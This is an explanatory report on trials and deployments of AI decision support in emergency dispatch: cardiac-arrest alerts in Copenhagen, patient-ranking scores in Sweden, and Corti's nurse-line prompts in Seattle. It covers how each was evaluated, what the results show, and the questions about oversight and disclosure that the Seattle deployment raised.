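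Most of the alerts that dispatchers ignored were probably false. Dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts, of which 2,122 (82%) did not concern a confirmed cardiac arrest. The alerts were probably even less reliable when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest. Across both groups, 1,519 false alerts came in calls that received less than a full cardiac arrest response, and dispatchers missed 54 real arrests. If dispatchers did not already suspect an arrest in these calls, only about one alert in 29 was correct. This estimate is rough because a dispatcher can send a full response without having recognised an arrest. But it suggests that dispatchers who had heard nothing alarming were usually right to disregard the alert.

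Whether such an alert is worth acting on depends on what the dispatcher has to do in response. Asking again about breathing takes a few seconds, which seems worthwhile to catch one arrest in every 29 calls. Sending an ambulance and a physician to all 29 is a much bigger commitment, and the trial's instructions required it of any dispatcher who accepted an alert. An instruction to repeat the breathing question first might have produced a different result, but the researchers tested only one version of the alert.

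False alerts are unlikely to have worn dispatchers down through sheer number, because the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day. A separate randomised trial of simulation training, registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, enrolled 52 Copenhagen dispatchers. If 52 people had shared the alerts equally, each would have seen about three a month, and a correct one about every two months. Dispatchers therefore had little chance to learn from experience when to trust the software.

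Training could have made up for some of that missing experience, and Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have provided more of it. There is some evidence that training can improve recognition, although not from training with this kind of software. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 studies, describes a Danish programme that trained dispatchers to follow their existing protocol strictly on every call and added pop-up reminders. The share of arrests they recognised rose from 82% to 93%. The study compared results before and after the programme without a randomised control group, so other changes may have contributed. It also covered arrests in general, where there is more room to improve than among arrests that software has already flagged. Still, it suggests that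 a centre where dispatchers often skip questions should consider fixing that before buying software, or at least at the same time.

None of these explanations rules out the others. The alerts could achieve only a little because few arrests were left to catch, and the 22 missed arrests show that dispatchers fell well short of even that. The trial provides less evidence about why. The high rate of false alerts gave dispatchers good reason to be cautious, but only their own accounts can show whether that was their reason.

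### Other limits of the trial

The software missed a quarter of all calls because its server was too small for the workload. The researchers found that the downtime was spread evenly across times of day, dispatchers, and calls with and without a cardiac arrest. It also occurred before randomisation, so it should not have favoured either group, and it mainly slowed the trial. But missing a quarter of calls is a serious problem for a centre considering relying on the software.

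The trial could not measure the risk that a blank screen would falsely reassure dispatchers. During the trial, they had good reason not to trust a blank screen, since the software might have been down or its alert suppressed. In routine use, with a reliable server, a blank screen would nearly always mean that the software had found nothing suspicious. Dispatchers might then relax too soon in the 15% of arrests that it fails to flag.

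The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls. A dispatcher who had seen alerts on earlier calls might have listened more carefully for gasping on calls where the alert was suppressed. This would have raised recognition in both groups and made the alerts look less useful than they were. The researchers had anticipated the problem. The trial's first aim, as listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, was to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of dispatchers paying more attention to cardiac arrest. But assigning each call at random cannot separate the two effects if the extra attention carries over to calls without an alert.

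This may have happened, since dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests without seeing an alert, up from 85% in the 2014 recordings. But four years had passed, and new staff, training or changes in procedure could also explain the rise. A trial that switched the alerts on and off for whole groups of dispatchers would have dealt with the problem better, but it would have needed more calls.

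Chance differences between the groups may also have hidden a small benefit. The caller could not reach the patient in 17 calls where the alert was shown, but in only eight where it was suppressed. The 2014 recordings had shown that such arrests are hard to recognise. The trial had only 54 missed arrests, so a few extra difficult calls in one group can affect the comparison.

The researchers registered the trial after it had started. Their paper dates the registration to August 2019, 11 months into the trial, but trials.co's copy of the registry entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (2019), lists it as first posted on 27 December, four days before the trial ended. The regional ethics committee had not required earlier registration. Late registration makes it harder to check whether researchers chose their main outcome after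 seeing the data. This is less of a concern here than usual because researchers who change outcomes generally do so to obtain a positive result, and this trial did not produce one.

The researchers had reasonable grounds for removing false alerts after randomisation. Nobody could know when an alert appeared whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, so the calls had to be sorted later. The researchers sorted them using a national registry instead of the dispatcher's opinion, and the share of false alerts was almost the same in both groups, at 82.2% and 81.2%. However, the main analysis leaves out how false alerts affected the calls in which they appeared. The researchers calculated how many more ambulances would have gone out if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, but did not compare what dispatchers actually sent when they saw a false alert and when they did not. They could also have compared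 how often dispatchers told callers to start CPR on someone who did not need it.

### From recognition to survival

Even a clear gain in recognition would not have shown that alerts save lives, because the trial's outcomes went no further than CPR instructions, though the registry entry also mentions the use of defibrillators and the dispatch of volunteers. The heart started beating again in 101 patients (31.8%) in the alert group and 97 (28.9%) in the other group, but the paper lists these figures among the patients' characteristics, not as a result.

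A larger trial in the same region shows why survival has to be measured directly. ESC (2026), a press release from the European Society of Cardiology, reports the results of HeartRunner, which tested whether sending nearby volunteers to a suspected cardiac arrest helps the patient. The volunteers get a smartphone alert and try to start CPR or fetch a defibrillator before the ambulance arrives. Fredrik Folke, who also worked on the software trial, led HeartRunner. The trial randomised emergency calls to the standard response with or without volunteers, and the analysis covered 2,060 suspected arrests.

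Volunteers clearly increased first aid. Where they were three to nine minutes away, the share of patients who received bystander CPR rose from 75% to 86%, and the share who received a shock from a bystander's defibrillator rose from 6% to 14%. But 30-day survival was 13% with volunteers and 14% without. Where volunteers were less than three minutes away, the figures were 15% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Folke attributes this to the area's ambulances, which arrive in about seven minutes and leave volunteers little time to make a difference.

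HeartRunner raised bystander CPR by 11 percentage points in one group without a measurable effect on survival. This does not show that dispatcher-assisted CPR is useless, because volunteers have to travel to the patient, whereas dispatchers in the software trial began CPR instructions after an average of two and a half minutes. But the software raised the rate of CPR instructions by at most 2.9 percentage points, a difference clearly within the range of chance, so a trial of alerts that measured survival would have to be very large.

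As a rough calculation, suppose that alerts really raise recognition by 2.6 points, that 70% of the additional patients therefore receive CPR, and that CPR adds 5.2 points to the chance of surviving in good neurological condition, as Cho and Sohn estimated from South Korean records. Alerts would then lead to about one more such survivor for every 1,000 flagged arrests, or one every two years at the trial's pace. The true number could be higher if recognition also brings a physician sooner, or lower if the Korean estimate overstates the benefit of CPR.

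Later steps can also fail. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the region alerted volunteers in only 57% of qualifying cardiac arrests. Even where the system works as planned, alerting volunteers does not always increase first aid. ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026) describes an app that did not significantly increase bystander CPR or defibrillator use.

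### What happened after the trial

No later randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts appears to have been published. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found only the Copenhagen trial when they searched in June 2024. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases up to August 2026 and found two randomised trials of AI in dispatch, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial of risk scores for patients waiting for an ambulance. They rated the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns" about bias, the middle of three grades. Their search excluded preprints and conference papers, so it could have missed a trial published only as one of these.

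Copenhagen adopted the software despite the trial's result. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects from the regional government, Region Hovedstaden, states that the software was in use as permanent decision support. It is unclear whether dispatchers there still use it in 2026. In the catalogue, Freddy Lippert, then head of the ambulance service and a co-author of the trial, says that dispatchers recognise 75% of cardiac arrests at best and that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more. That figure resembles the gap between the software and dispatchers when each worked separately. The catalogue does not mention that the gain was 2.6 percentage points when dispatchers saw the alerts.

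There were still reasonable arguments for keeping the software. The trial found no sign that alerts reduced recognition or delayed CPR, and the best estimate was a small improvement. A centre that has already paid for a system might accept some false alerts in return for recognising a few more arrests a year. But it would be keeping the software for a small benefit that may not be real, so it would need to continue monitoring to find out.

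Some of the researchers have since started working on stroke. Præhospitalt Center, the ambulance service of neighbouring Region Zealand, wrote in its 2024 research report that it was introducing stroke recognition software on its emergency line and would evaluate the effect in 2025 using the national stroke registry. It was also retraining the model on local emergency calls and changing the display to show dispatchers which words had led to the software's assessment. If the display shows "snoring", for instance, the dispatcher can judge whether the caller was describing someone who was dying or just asleep.

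## The Swedish randomised trial of risk scores when ambulances are short

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), the other randomised trial of AI in dispatch, tested whether a risk score helps dispatchers choose which waiting patient gets the next ambulance. Dispatchers in two Swedish regions sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs, in 68.3% of cases with the score and 62.5% without it. The gain is borderline statistically significant, but the Swedish dispatchers, unlike most of Copenhagen's, clearly acted on the advice.

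### Who gets the next ambulance

The MADLAD trial took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, which have 32 ambulances between them at peak hours. In each region's dispatch centre, two or three nurses answer calls and set priorities, and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. Patients with priority 1A or 1B get an ambulance with lights and siren. Those with 2A or 2B get one without, and they do most of the waiting, because the dispatcher usually keeps an ambulance free for the next priority 1 call. The median wait in the trial was 45 minutes. Nurses are supposed to reassess 2A patients after 30 minutes and 2B patients after an hour, according to a presentation by Sjukvårdens Larmcentral (2025), the organisation that runs the centres.

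The priority level is little help in choosing between patients who share it. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) points out that most dispatch systems cannot show which calls can safely wait. The patients are also hard to tell apart. The trial's registry entry, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, describes them as often elderly, with non-specific symptoms.

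Some priority 2 patients turn out to be seriously ill. Sjukvårdens Larmcentral's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2023* (2024), shows that the share of priority 2 patients whom crews brought in as priority 1 rose from 4.9% in 2020 to 6.1% in 2023. The organisation attributes the rise to longer waits, since calls had increased and ambulances had not. The figure does not separate patients who got worse while waiting from those whom nurses had under-triaged at the start.

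Over-triage of other patients adds to the shortage. In *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*, Wibring, Lingman and colleagues (2022) studied patients with chest pain in another Swedish county. Dispatchers gave 65% of them the highest priority, although only 17% had a high-risk condition.

### How the risk scores work

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues built the first version from Uppsala's dispatch and hospital records and described it in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019). They trained it on 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 13,595 from 2018. The software used each patient's age and sex, the time of the call, the distance to the nearest emergency department, any recent earlier calls, and the answers nurses had entered in their question system.

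The method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees one after another. The first tree might predict a higher chance of hospital admission for patients over 75. The second tree corrects some of the remaining errors, perhaps by raising the estimate for younger patients who are short of breath, and each later tree corrects some of the errors still left. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

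The team trained separate models to predict hospital admission, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and death within two days. They put the three predictions on a common scale and averaged them to get the risk score.

The researchers measured accuracy with the c-index, the chance that a patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the risk score with the priority the nurse had set and with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature.

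| Outcome | Nurse's priority | Risk score from the call | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The risk score predicted all three outcomes better than the nurses' priorities did. It even predicted admission better than NEWS, which dispatchers cannot use because it requires examining the patient. But the nurses' priorities have only four levels, so many patients are tied, which pulls the c-index for those priorities towards 0.5.

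A fairer comparison has the software sort patients into the same four levels, with the same number in each. The share of 1A patients who needed critical care would then have risen from 15% to 22%, and the share of 2B patients who needed it would have fallen from 4% to 1%.

In the same exercise, the software did worse than nurses at keeping patients who received ambulance care out of the lowest level. Crews had given some care to 61% of the patients nurses put in that level, compared with 75% of those the software would have put there. The share of patients in that level who travelled to hospital with lights and siren would have risen from 1.7% to 6.1%. The software predicted who would need a hospital, but nurses also have to judge who needs an ambulance quickly. Spangler and colleagues note that someone with a severe allergic reaction needs urgent treatment from the crew but often little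 hospital care afterwards.

For the trial, the team changed the outcomes to include what happens before hospital. The new version estimated the chance of four events:

- the crew finds something abnormal in its first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness
- the patient travels to hospital with lights and siren
- the crew gives treatment, such as medication or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance
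- the patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days.

Compared with each of the last two events, the first counted four times as much and the second twice as much. The team also included 1,432 common words and word pairs from the free-text call notes.

### How a ranking differs from an alert

Suppose three priority 2A patients are waiting when an ambulance becomes free. The probabilities below are invented, and the score, which runs from 0 to 8, is a simplified version of the one used in the trial.

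| Waiting patient | Abnormal first check (×4) | Siren to hospital (×2) | Treatment by crew (×1) | Admission or death (×1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 84, fever and weakness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| Man, 71, dizziness | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Man, 58, back pain | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

Alert software would compare each score with a threshold. With a threshold of 4 it would flag no one, and with a threshold of 2 it would flag two patients and leave the dispatcher to choose between them. A ranking uses no threshold, and it would put the woman first even if the software overestimated everyone's risk by half. In alert software, that error would produce many false alerts.

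Following a ranking also requires no extra ambulance, because one is being sent out anyway. But a patient's place depends on who else is in the queue. If a fourth patient with a score of 3.5 called, the woman would drop to second place even though her condition hadn't changed.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024. When an ambulance came free and at least two eligible patients were waiting, the ambulance dispatcher selected them on screen and pressed a button to compare them. The software then randomly assigned the whole group to the intervention or control arm. In the intervention arm, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. The dispatcher could click on the mark for more information. In the control arm, the software stored the scores without showing them.

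In both arms, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had triaged the patients before sending the ambulance. According to the registry entry, staff were "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking.

Patients had to be adults with priority 2A or 2B, a complete call record and a valid Swedish identity number. Dispatchers were told to leave out cases in which something other than illness should decide which patient got the ambulance, such as when one patient was much closer to it or was lying outdoors in the cold. They also left out calls that came in more than 30 minutes apart.

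The primary outcome was whether the first available ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, based on the first vital signs the crew recorded. Ties for the highest score counted as correct. In the example above, suppose the crews later measured a NEWS of 5 for the woman, 6 for the dizzy man and 1 for the man with back pain. Sending the ambulance to the woman would count as just as large an error as sending it to the man with back pain.

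Dispatchers randomised 1,845 of these decisions. The researchers excluded 350 because no ambulance had gone to any of the patients before the next comparison, and another 250 because a patient declined to take part when told about the study afterwards. That left 1,245 decisions about 2,764 patients, fewer than the planned 1,500 decisions. The team stopped the trial early so that it could be included in a doctoral thesis. Västmanland joined only in June 2024, and Uppsala supplied 1,106 of the decisions, so this was nearly a single-centre trial.

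### What the trial found

Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest NEWS in 68.3% of decisions with the ranking and 62.5% without it. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047), where 1 would mean no difference.

If the effect is real, the ranking leads to one more correct choice in about every 17 decisions and nearly doubles dispatchers' advantage over choosing at random, from about 7 percentage points to nearly 13. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

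About 4% to 5% of the values needed to calculate NEWS were still missing after the researchers searched hospital records, so they filled the gaps with repeated statistical estimates. This process is partly random, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing its starting number alone can make the trial's result significant or non-significant. They ask readers not to treat the p-value as a pass or fail.

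The secondary outcomes also favoured the ranking. At the Uppsala site, the ambulance went to the patient with the highest score for the four events the model was trained to predict. This happened in 69.6% of decisions with the ranking and 63.0% without it (odds ratio 1.31, interval 1.01 to 1.72). With the ranking, the patient who got the first ambulance had a NEWS 1.08 points higher on average than those who waited, compared with 0.62 points in the control arm, but the difference between the arms was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

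The researchers judged both the software and the dispatchers by NEWS, which the model had not trained on, to avoid giving either an unfair advantage. But they had set the weights for the four events so that the risk score would behave similarly to NEWS, which somewhat favours the software. A nurse who put a patient in severe pain ahead of one with a slight fever might also have made a reasonable choice that would count as wrong under NEWS.

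The trial also cannot show whether patients came to less harm. A data monitoring committee found no incidents or safety problems, but the researchers did not compare deaths or complications between the two arms. They used deaths and hospital admissions only to judge which patient had been sicker.

An unplanned analysis suggests that the ranking also saved time. In the intervention arm, the chosen patient got an ambulance a median of 96 seconds after the dispatcher pressed the button, compared with 202 seconds in the control arm. Dispatchers and nurses may have agreed sooner when they saw a patient named on the screen. They may also have discussed the patients less thoroughly, but the trial did not record their conversations.

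The intervention arm had 660 decisions and the control arm had 585, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers who were assigned to the control arm tried again in the hope of seeing the ranking. The researchers had expected this and programmed the software to keep the same patients in the same arm, but a dispatcher could get a new assignment by adding another patient. Patients in the two arms were similar in age, sex and average NEWS, so the imbalance probably did not distort the result much.

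### When dispatchers followed the ranking

Dispatchers chose the patient whom the software ranked first in 80.9% of decisions when they could see the ranking, and in 54.0% when they could not. The advice therefore seems to have changed about 27 choices in every 100, many more than the gain of about six correct choices. Some of the other changes will have swapped one patient for another with the same NEWS, and some were probably for the worse.

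In another unplanned analysis, always following the ranking would have been correct in 72.2% of decisions. Dispatchers in the intervention arm overrode the ranking about 126 times, for a net loss of about 26 correct choices as measured by NEWS. The overrides may look better by a measure that includes what the nurses knew from the call, such as how frightened or isolated a patient was.

The confidence colours were meant to help dispatchers judge when to trust the software, but dispatchers apparently did not use them that way. The model's first choice had the highest NEWS 78.5% of the time when the model was confident and 67.4% when it was not. Yet dispatchers followed red markings, which signalled confidence, only slightly more often than orange ones (81.7% and 80.3%).

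The researchers calculated how often decisions would have been correct if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers the rest. The result was 71.8%, almost the same as following the software in every case. But the dispatchers had also seen the ranking, so the calculation does not show how well they would have decided the uncertain cases on their own.

Compliance may have declined over time. The researchers found no significant trend, but they estimated that the odds of following the ranking fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). Over nearly four years, a decline of that size would roughly halve the odds. The model's accuracy showed no steady decline, although the team retrained it in December 2021 after an early sign of deterioration and again when Västmanland joined.

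The software prioritised patients with breathing difficulty, fever or infection more often than the dispatchers did, along with those whom nurses had recorded as having general problems of old age. Other centres could not simply copy it, because it relies on the questions and notes of Swedish nurses. Spangler and colleagues expect the benefit to be larger where call-takers have less medical training, since there would be more mistakes to correct. That is plausible, but less experienced staff might also write less informative notes, which would make the score less accurate.

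### Why the result differs from Copenhagen's

The main results do not support the conclusion that rankings work and alerts do not. The counts from Copenhagen give an odds ratio of about 1.4 for recognising a cardiac arrest with the alert, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.5. That estimate is slightly higher than Sweden's and much less precise. The Swedish result narrowly met the conventional threshold for significance and the Copenhagen result did not, but the two effects could easily be the same size.

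The dispatchers' behaviour is a better basis for comparison. In Sweden the advice changed about a quarter of the dispatchers' choices, whereas the alerts in Copenhagen hardly affected how quickly dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest.

The type of decision probably explains much of this. A Swedish dispatcher had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the ranking required no more resources than ignoring it. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending an ambulance and a physician in response to a warning that was usually false. Advice could also help more in Sweden, because dispatchers there did only a little better than chance on their own, while those in Copenhagen already recognised most of the flagged arrests.

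The time dispatchers had may also have mattered. Copenhagen's dispatchers saw the alert while questioning a caller. The Swedish ambulance dispatcher was choosing among patients whose calls nurses had already handled, and took more than three minutes to choose without the ranking, which is long enough to read a marking and ask a nurse about it. Neither trial varied the time available, so its effect is a guess.

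It is harder to say whether advice works better before a person has formed a view. The Swedish dispatchers saw the ranking before they conferred with the nurses, so it could have been the starting point for their discussion. But the nurses had already assessed every patient, and the dispatcher may already have favoured one patient before pressing the button. On average, the Copenhagen alerts came before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but some dispatchers may already have suspected one. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to show some dispatchers the ranking immediately and others only after they had named their own first choice.

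Several other differences could explain why the Swedish dispatchers were more willing to follow the software. They pressed a button to get its advice, and only in cases they thought suitable, whereas Copenhagen's software interrupted calls automatically. They usually had not taken the calls themselves, so they had less first-hand knowledge to weigh against the score than Copenhagen dispatchers, who were listening to the caller. The tool's developers had also studied how the centres worked before the trial and changed the design as a result, according to *EMDAI*, a project summary from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund the project.

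## Seattle's prompts to send callers to a nurse line

Since December 2023, Corti's AI has analysed every medical call to 911 in Seattle and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance straight away. Transfers rose by 32%, but Seattle introduced the software without a control group. The city also does not track what happens to callers after a transfer, so it cannot say how many of them needed an ambulance quickly.

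### From completed calls to live ones

The Seattle Fire Department, which dispatches the city's ambulances, began working with Corti in 2018, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), the Seattle Times investigation that made the live prompts widely known. The newspaper reports that a data-sharing agreement the two signed in 2019 described software that would analyse voices and intonation and train itself on real 911 calls. Corti told the newspaper that it does not own the Seattle data and may not use it to train models for other customers. A case study by Corti describes a research partnership in Seattle, an area already known for high survival after cardiac arrest, that was meant to build on the company's work in Copenhagen.

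Also in 2019, a city technology officer warned the Fire Department in a memo that the project carried equity risks. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a later Seattle Times story, says she knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo mentioned accents and disabilities. She recommended several ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. The department seems to have followed almost none of this advice.

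At first the department used the AI only to check calls that had already ended. Staff had been doing this by hand, copying timestamps from the audio into a spreadsheet. One call could take 30 to 40 minutes to review, according to a webinar summary by Corti, so staff could review only a small percentage of calls. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the AI could quickly check many more to make sure dispatchers were asking the right questions. This use of the software is fairly safe because no caller is waiting for help when it makes a mistake, though a dispatcher may get bad feedback.

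Lombard says the department did not use AI during live calls until December 2023, and then only to suggest transfers to the nurse line. Corti's chief executive has written that AI in cities like Seattle has provided "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless the chief executive was counting the custom call-taking software the department adopted from Corti around 2019.

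### Where a transferred caller goes

The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a city council committee in September 2026 that a message can appear on the dispatcher's screen based on the caller's words, pace and tone, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Lombard says dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring the message.

It is less clear how the software decides which calls are suitable. In a March 2024 IWCE conference talk, *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*, a Corti manager proposed training models on a centre's own procedures and past calls. If Seattle's model was trained this way, it may partly have learned which callers dispatchers used to transfer. Those are not necessarily the callers who could safely go without an ambulance.

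The nurses work at a call centre in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), which also provides most of Seattle's basic ambulance transport to hospital. They can give advice, connect the caller to a virtual appointment, pay for an Uber to a clinic, or order an ambulance. An ambulance ordered after a transfer is subject to different rules.

AMR's ambulances generally have to meet the city's time standards, or the company faces penalties. When the nurse line opened in 2022, the Fire Department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from both the standards and the city's tracking. Steen (2026) reports a limit of 11.5 minutes and $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2022, in *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*, which also briefly covers the committee's discussion of the software.

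This gives AMR a financial reason to favour the nurse line, because it faces no penalty for arriving late when a nurse ordered the ambulance. The city's dispatchers, not AMR, choose which callers to transfer, using prompts from a different contractor. The conflict of interest matters most after the transfer, when AMR's nurse decides whether to order an ambulance and AMR decides how soon one can go.

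The department mainly argues that it needs the arrangement because it has too few vehicles. Scoggins told the committee that calls were rising rapidly and that the department has only so many units to send, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). An ambulance that isn't sent to someone with a sore throat can go to someone with chest pain. Dami and colleagues found a high rate of over-triage in Switzerland, which makes this argument plausible.

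### What the rise in transfers can show

In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said that thanks to the company's technology and "real-time prompting", the department was sending over 50% more referrals to nurse lines. In May 2026, a department spokesperson told Beekman that the true figure was 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

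Even the corrected figure does not show that the prompts caused the increase. The nurse line had opened only in 2022, so dispatchers may still have been getting used to it when the prompts began, and transfers might have kept rising without the prompts. Call volume was also growing. If dispatchers took 10% more medical calls in the second period, a 32% rise in transfers would be only a 20% rise in the share of calls transferred. Any change in staffing, training or protocol would also affect the count.

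The count also does not show whether the additional transfers were good decisions. The invented figures below illustrate two possible outcomes of the same 32% increase.

| | Before prompts | After, if all extra transfers are suitable | After, if a quarter of extra transfers are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers transferred | 1,000 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Callers who needed an ambulance quickly | 20 | 20 | 100 |
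| Share of transfers that were mistakes | 2% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

In the first case, the prompts free up ambulances without harming patients, while in the second they multiply the number of dangerous transfers by five. The department would see the same increase either way. It is somewhat reassuring that the transfers followed protocol, but a protocol can still produce the wrong answer if the description is vague or misleading.

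The department introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. The best evidence about the prompts' effect comes from Sayre, who spoke in April 2025 at a cardiac arrest research symposium organised by CanSAVE (2025). According to the symposium report, which Beekman cites, he said that dispatchers had not become more consistent.

Suppose one dispatcher transfers 4% of calls and another transfers 12%. If the prompts worked as intended, the first dispatcher's rate should move closer to the second's, or both might move towards a rate in between. If both dispatchers instead increase their transfers by 32%, their rates rise to 5.3% and 15.8%, and the gap widens. This could happen if the dispatchers who already liked the nurse line were also the most willing to follow prompts, or if something else, such as pressure on ambulances,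 led everyone to transfer more callers. The lack of improvement in consistency therefore gives some reason to doubt that the prompts caused the whole 32% rise, although they could have.

To find out, the department could have suppressed a random half of the prompts, as Copenhagen did with its alerts. With call volume and staffing the same for both halves, comparing them would have shown how often a prompt changed the dispatcher's decision. The department would also have needed to follow up the patients to learn whether the changed decisions were good.

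Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for calls about more serious conditions. Given the symposium's subject, he may have meant alerts for emergencies such as cardiac arrest. If so, the rise in nurse-line transfers is very weak evidence about whether those alerts would work. The Copenhagen trial is much more relevant, and it found no clear benefit.

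### Calls that leave the city's records

Steen reports that the city had diverted an estimated 9,000 calls to the nurse line and had no data on what happened next. One presenter told the committee about a diverted call, "It's gone." The estimate has no dates, and some of the transfers may have happened without a prompt, so it shows roughly how many patients the city has no follow-up data on, but not how many people the AI affected.

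Scoggins told the committee that because the department has identified these calls as lower-level emergencies, they are "now out of our system" and it is up to AMR to track them. This reasoning is circular when the purpose of tracking is to find mistakes. The city most needs to know about callers whom a dispatcher wrongly judged to have a minor problem, but it stops following them because of that judgement.

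Missing records also make it hard to judge the benefit to other patients. According to Steen, the presenters said that ambulance response times appeared to have improved. They may have, since fewer trips to minor cases should leave more ambulances free. But the figures could also improve because the city no longer counts ambulances ordered by nurses. If two of ten patients wait three hours and the city leaves those two out, the average wait falls even though no ambulance has arrived sooner.

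If Corti retrains its model on past calls without outcomes, the training data won't distinguish transfers that ended badly from those that ended well, and the model could learn to recommend the same mistakes again. Dispatchers, too, would rarely find out which of the prompts they had followed were wrong.

When Beekman first reported on the prompts, the department could not share figures on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. It also could not provide a detailed account of its spending on Corti, which is currently about $260,000 a year. In September, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but gave few details. Sayre is a professor there, so it would help to know whether he or anyone else involved in the deployment is taking part in the evaluation. The results were still not public in early November.

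A useful evaluation would measure how long patients waited when a nurse ordered an ambulance, how many transferred callers phoned 911 again, and how many went to hospital or died within a few days. It would also compare these results with those of similar callers whom dispatchers did not transfer. AMR may hold some of this information, but much of the rest would have to come from hospitals and state death records.

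Beekman reports that some other cities track ambulances ordered by nurses and hold them to time standards. Bob Kettle, who chairs Seattle's public safety committee, wants the city to track these waits and consider similar standards. However, AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and Scoggins says that any change before it ends would need the company's agreement. As of the September meeting, the department had not asked for a change.

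### Pamela Hogan's death

The most serious known case involving the nurse line happened before the live prompts existed. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 and was transferred to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, even though she called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

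The department started using AI prompts in December 2023, after her call was transferred, so her death is evidence about the nurse line rather than the AI prompts. She called 911 repeatedly, but an ambulance did not reach her in time. The long wait did not breach AMR's contract with the city. Scoggins and Kettle acknowledged at the September meeting that the city does not track such waits, so city officials cannot say whether hers was unusual.

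OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, states that the use of AI contributed to delayed emergency responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". The database labels the summary as AI-generated. The lawsuit appears to be the one over Hogan's death, since Beekman's reports mention no other. People made the decision in Hogan's case without AI, so the entry is not evidence of a death linked to dispatch AI.

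The case still has some bearing on the prompts, because the exemption that applied to Hogan's ambulance remains in place and the software encourages dispatchers to send more people to the same nurse line. If the line handles some patients badly, more transfers will expose more people to that risk, even if every prompt is correct under the department's protocol. Seattle could reduce the risk without changing the software by restoring the time standard and giving transferred callers who phone back a reliable route to an ambulance.

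### The dispute over disclosure

The city was examining problems with the nurse line before the public learned about the AI. In March 2026, Kettle discussed gaps in the 911 system on Seattle Channel, the city's broadcaster. In late May, two months after The Seattle Times began asking, the Fire Department confirmed that it used live prompts. The newspaper published its investigation on 14 June.

Callers received no notice of the AI during the call or on the department's website. The headline "Nobody was told", which ran above *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) on the technology site TNW, is true of callers, but the project was not a complete secret. Corti had advertised its work in Seattle for years, and its 2024 news release mentioned the live prompts. The city had also included Corti in a public list of AI pilots.

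That list may have misled residents more than it informed them. The Urbanist, a local news site, reported that the list described Corti as a completed pilot that had analysed non-emergency calls. In fact, the software was analysing every medical call, including those about cardiac arrests, and the department was still using it.

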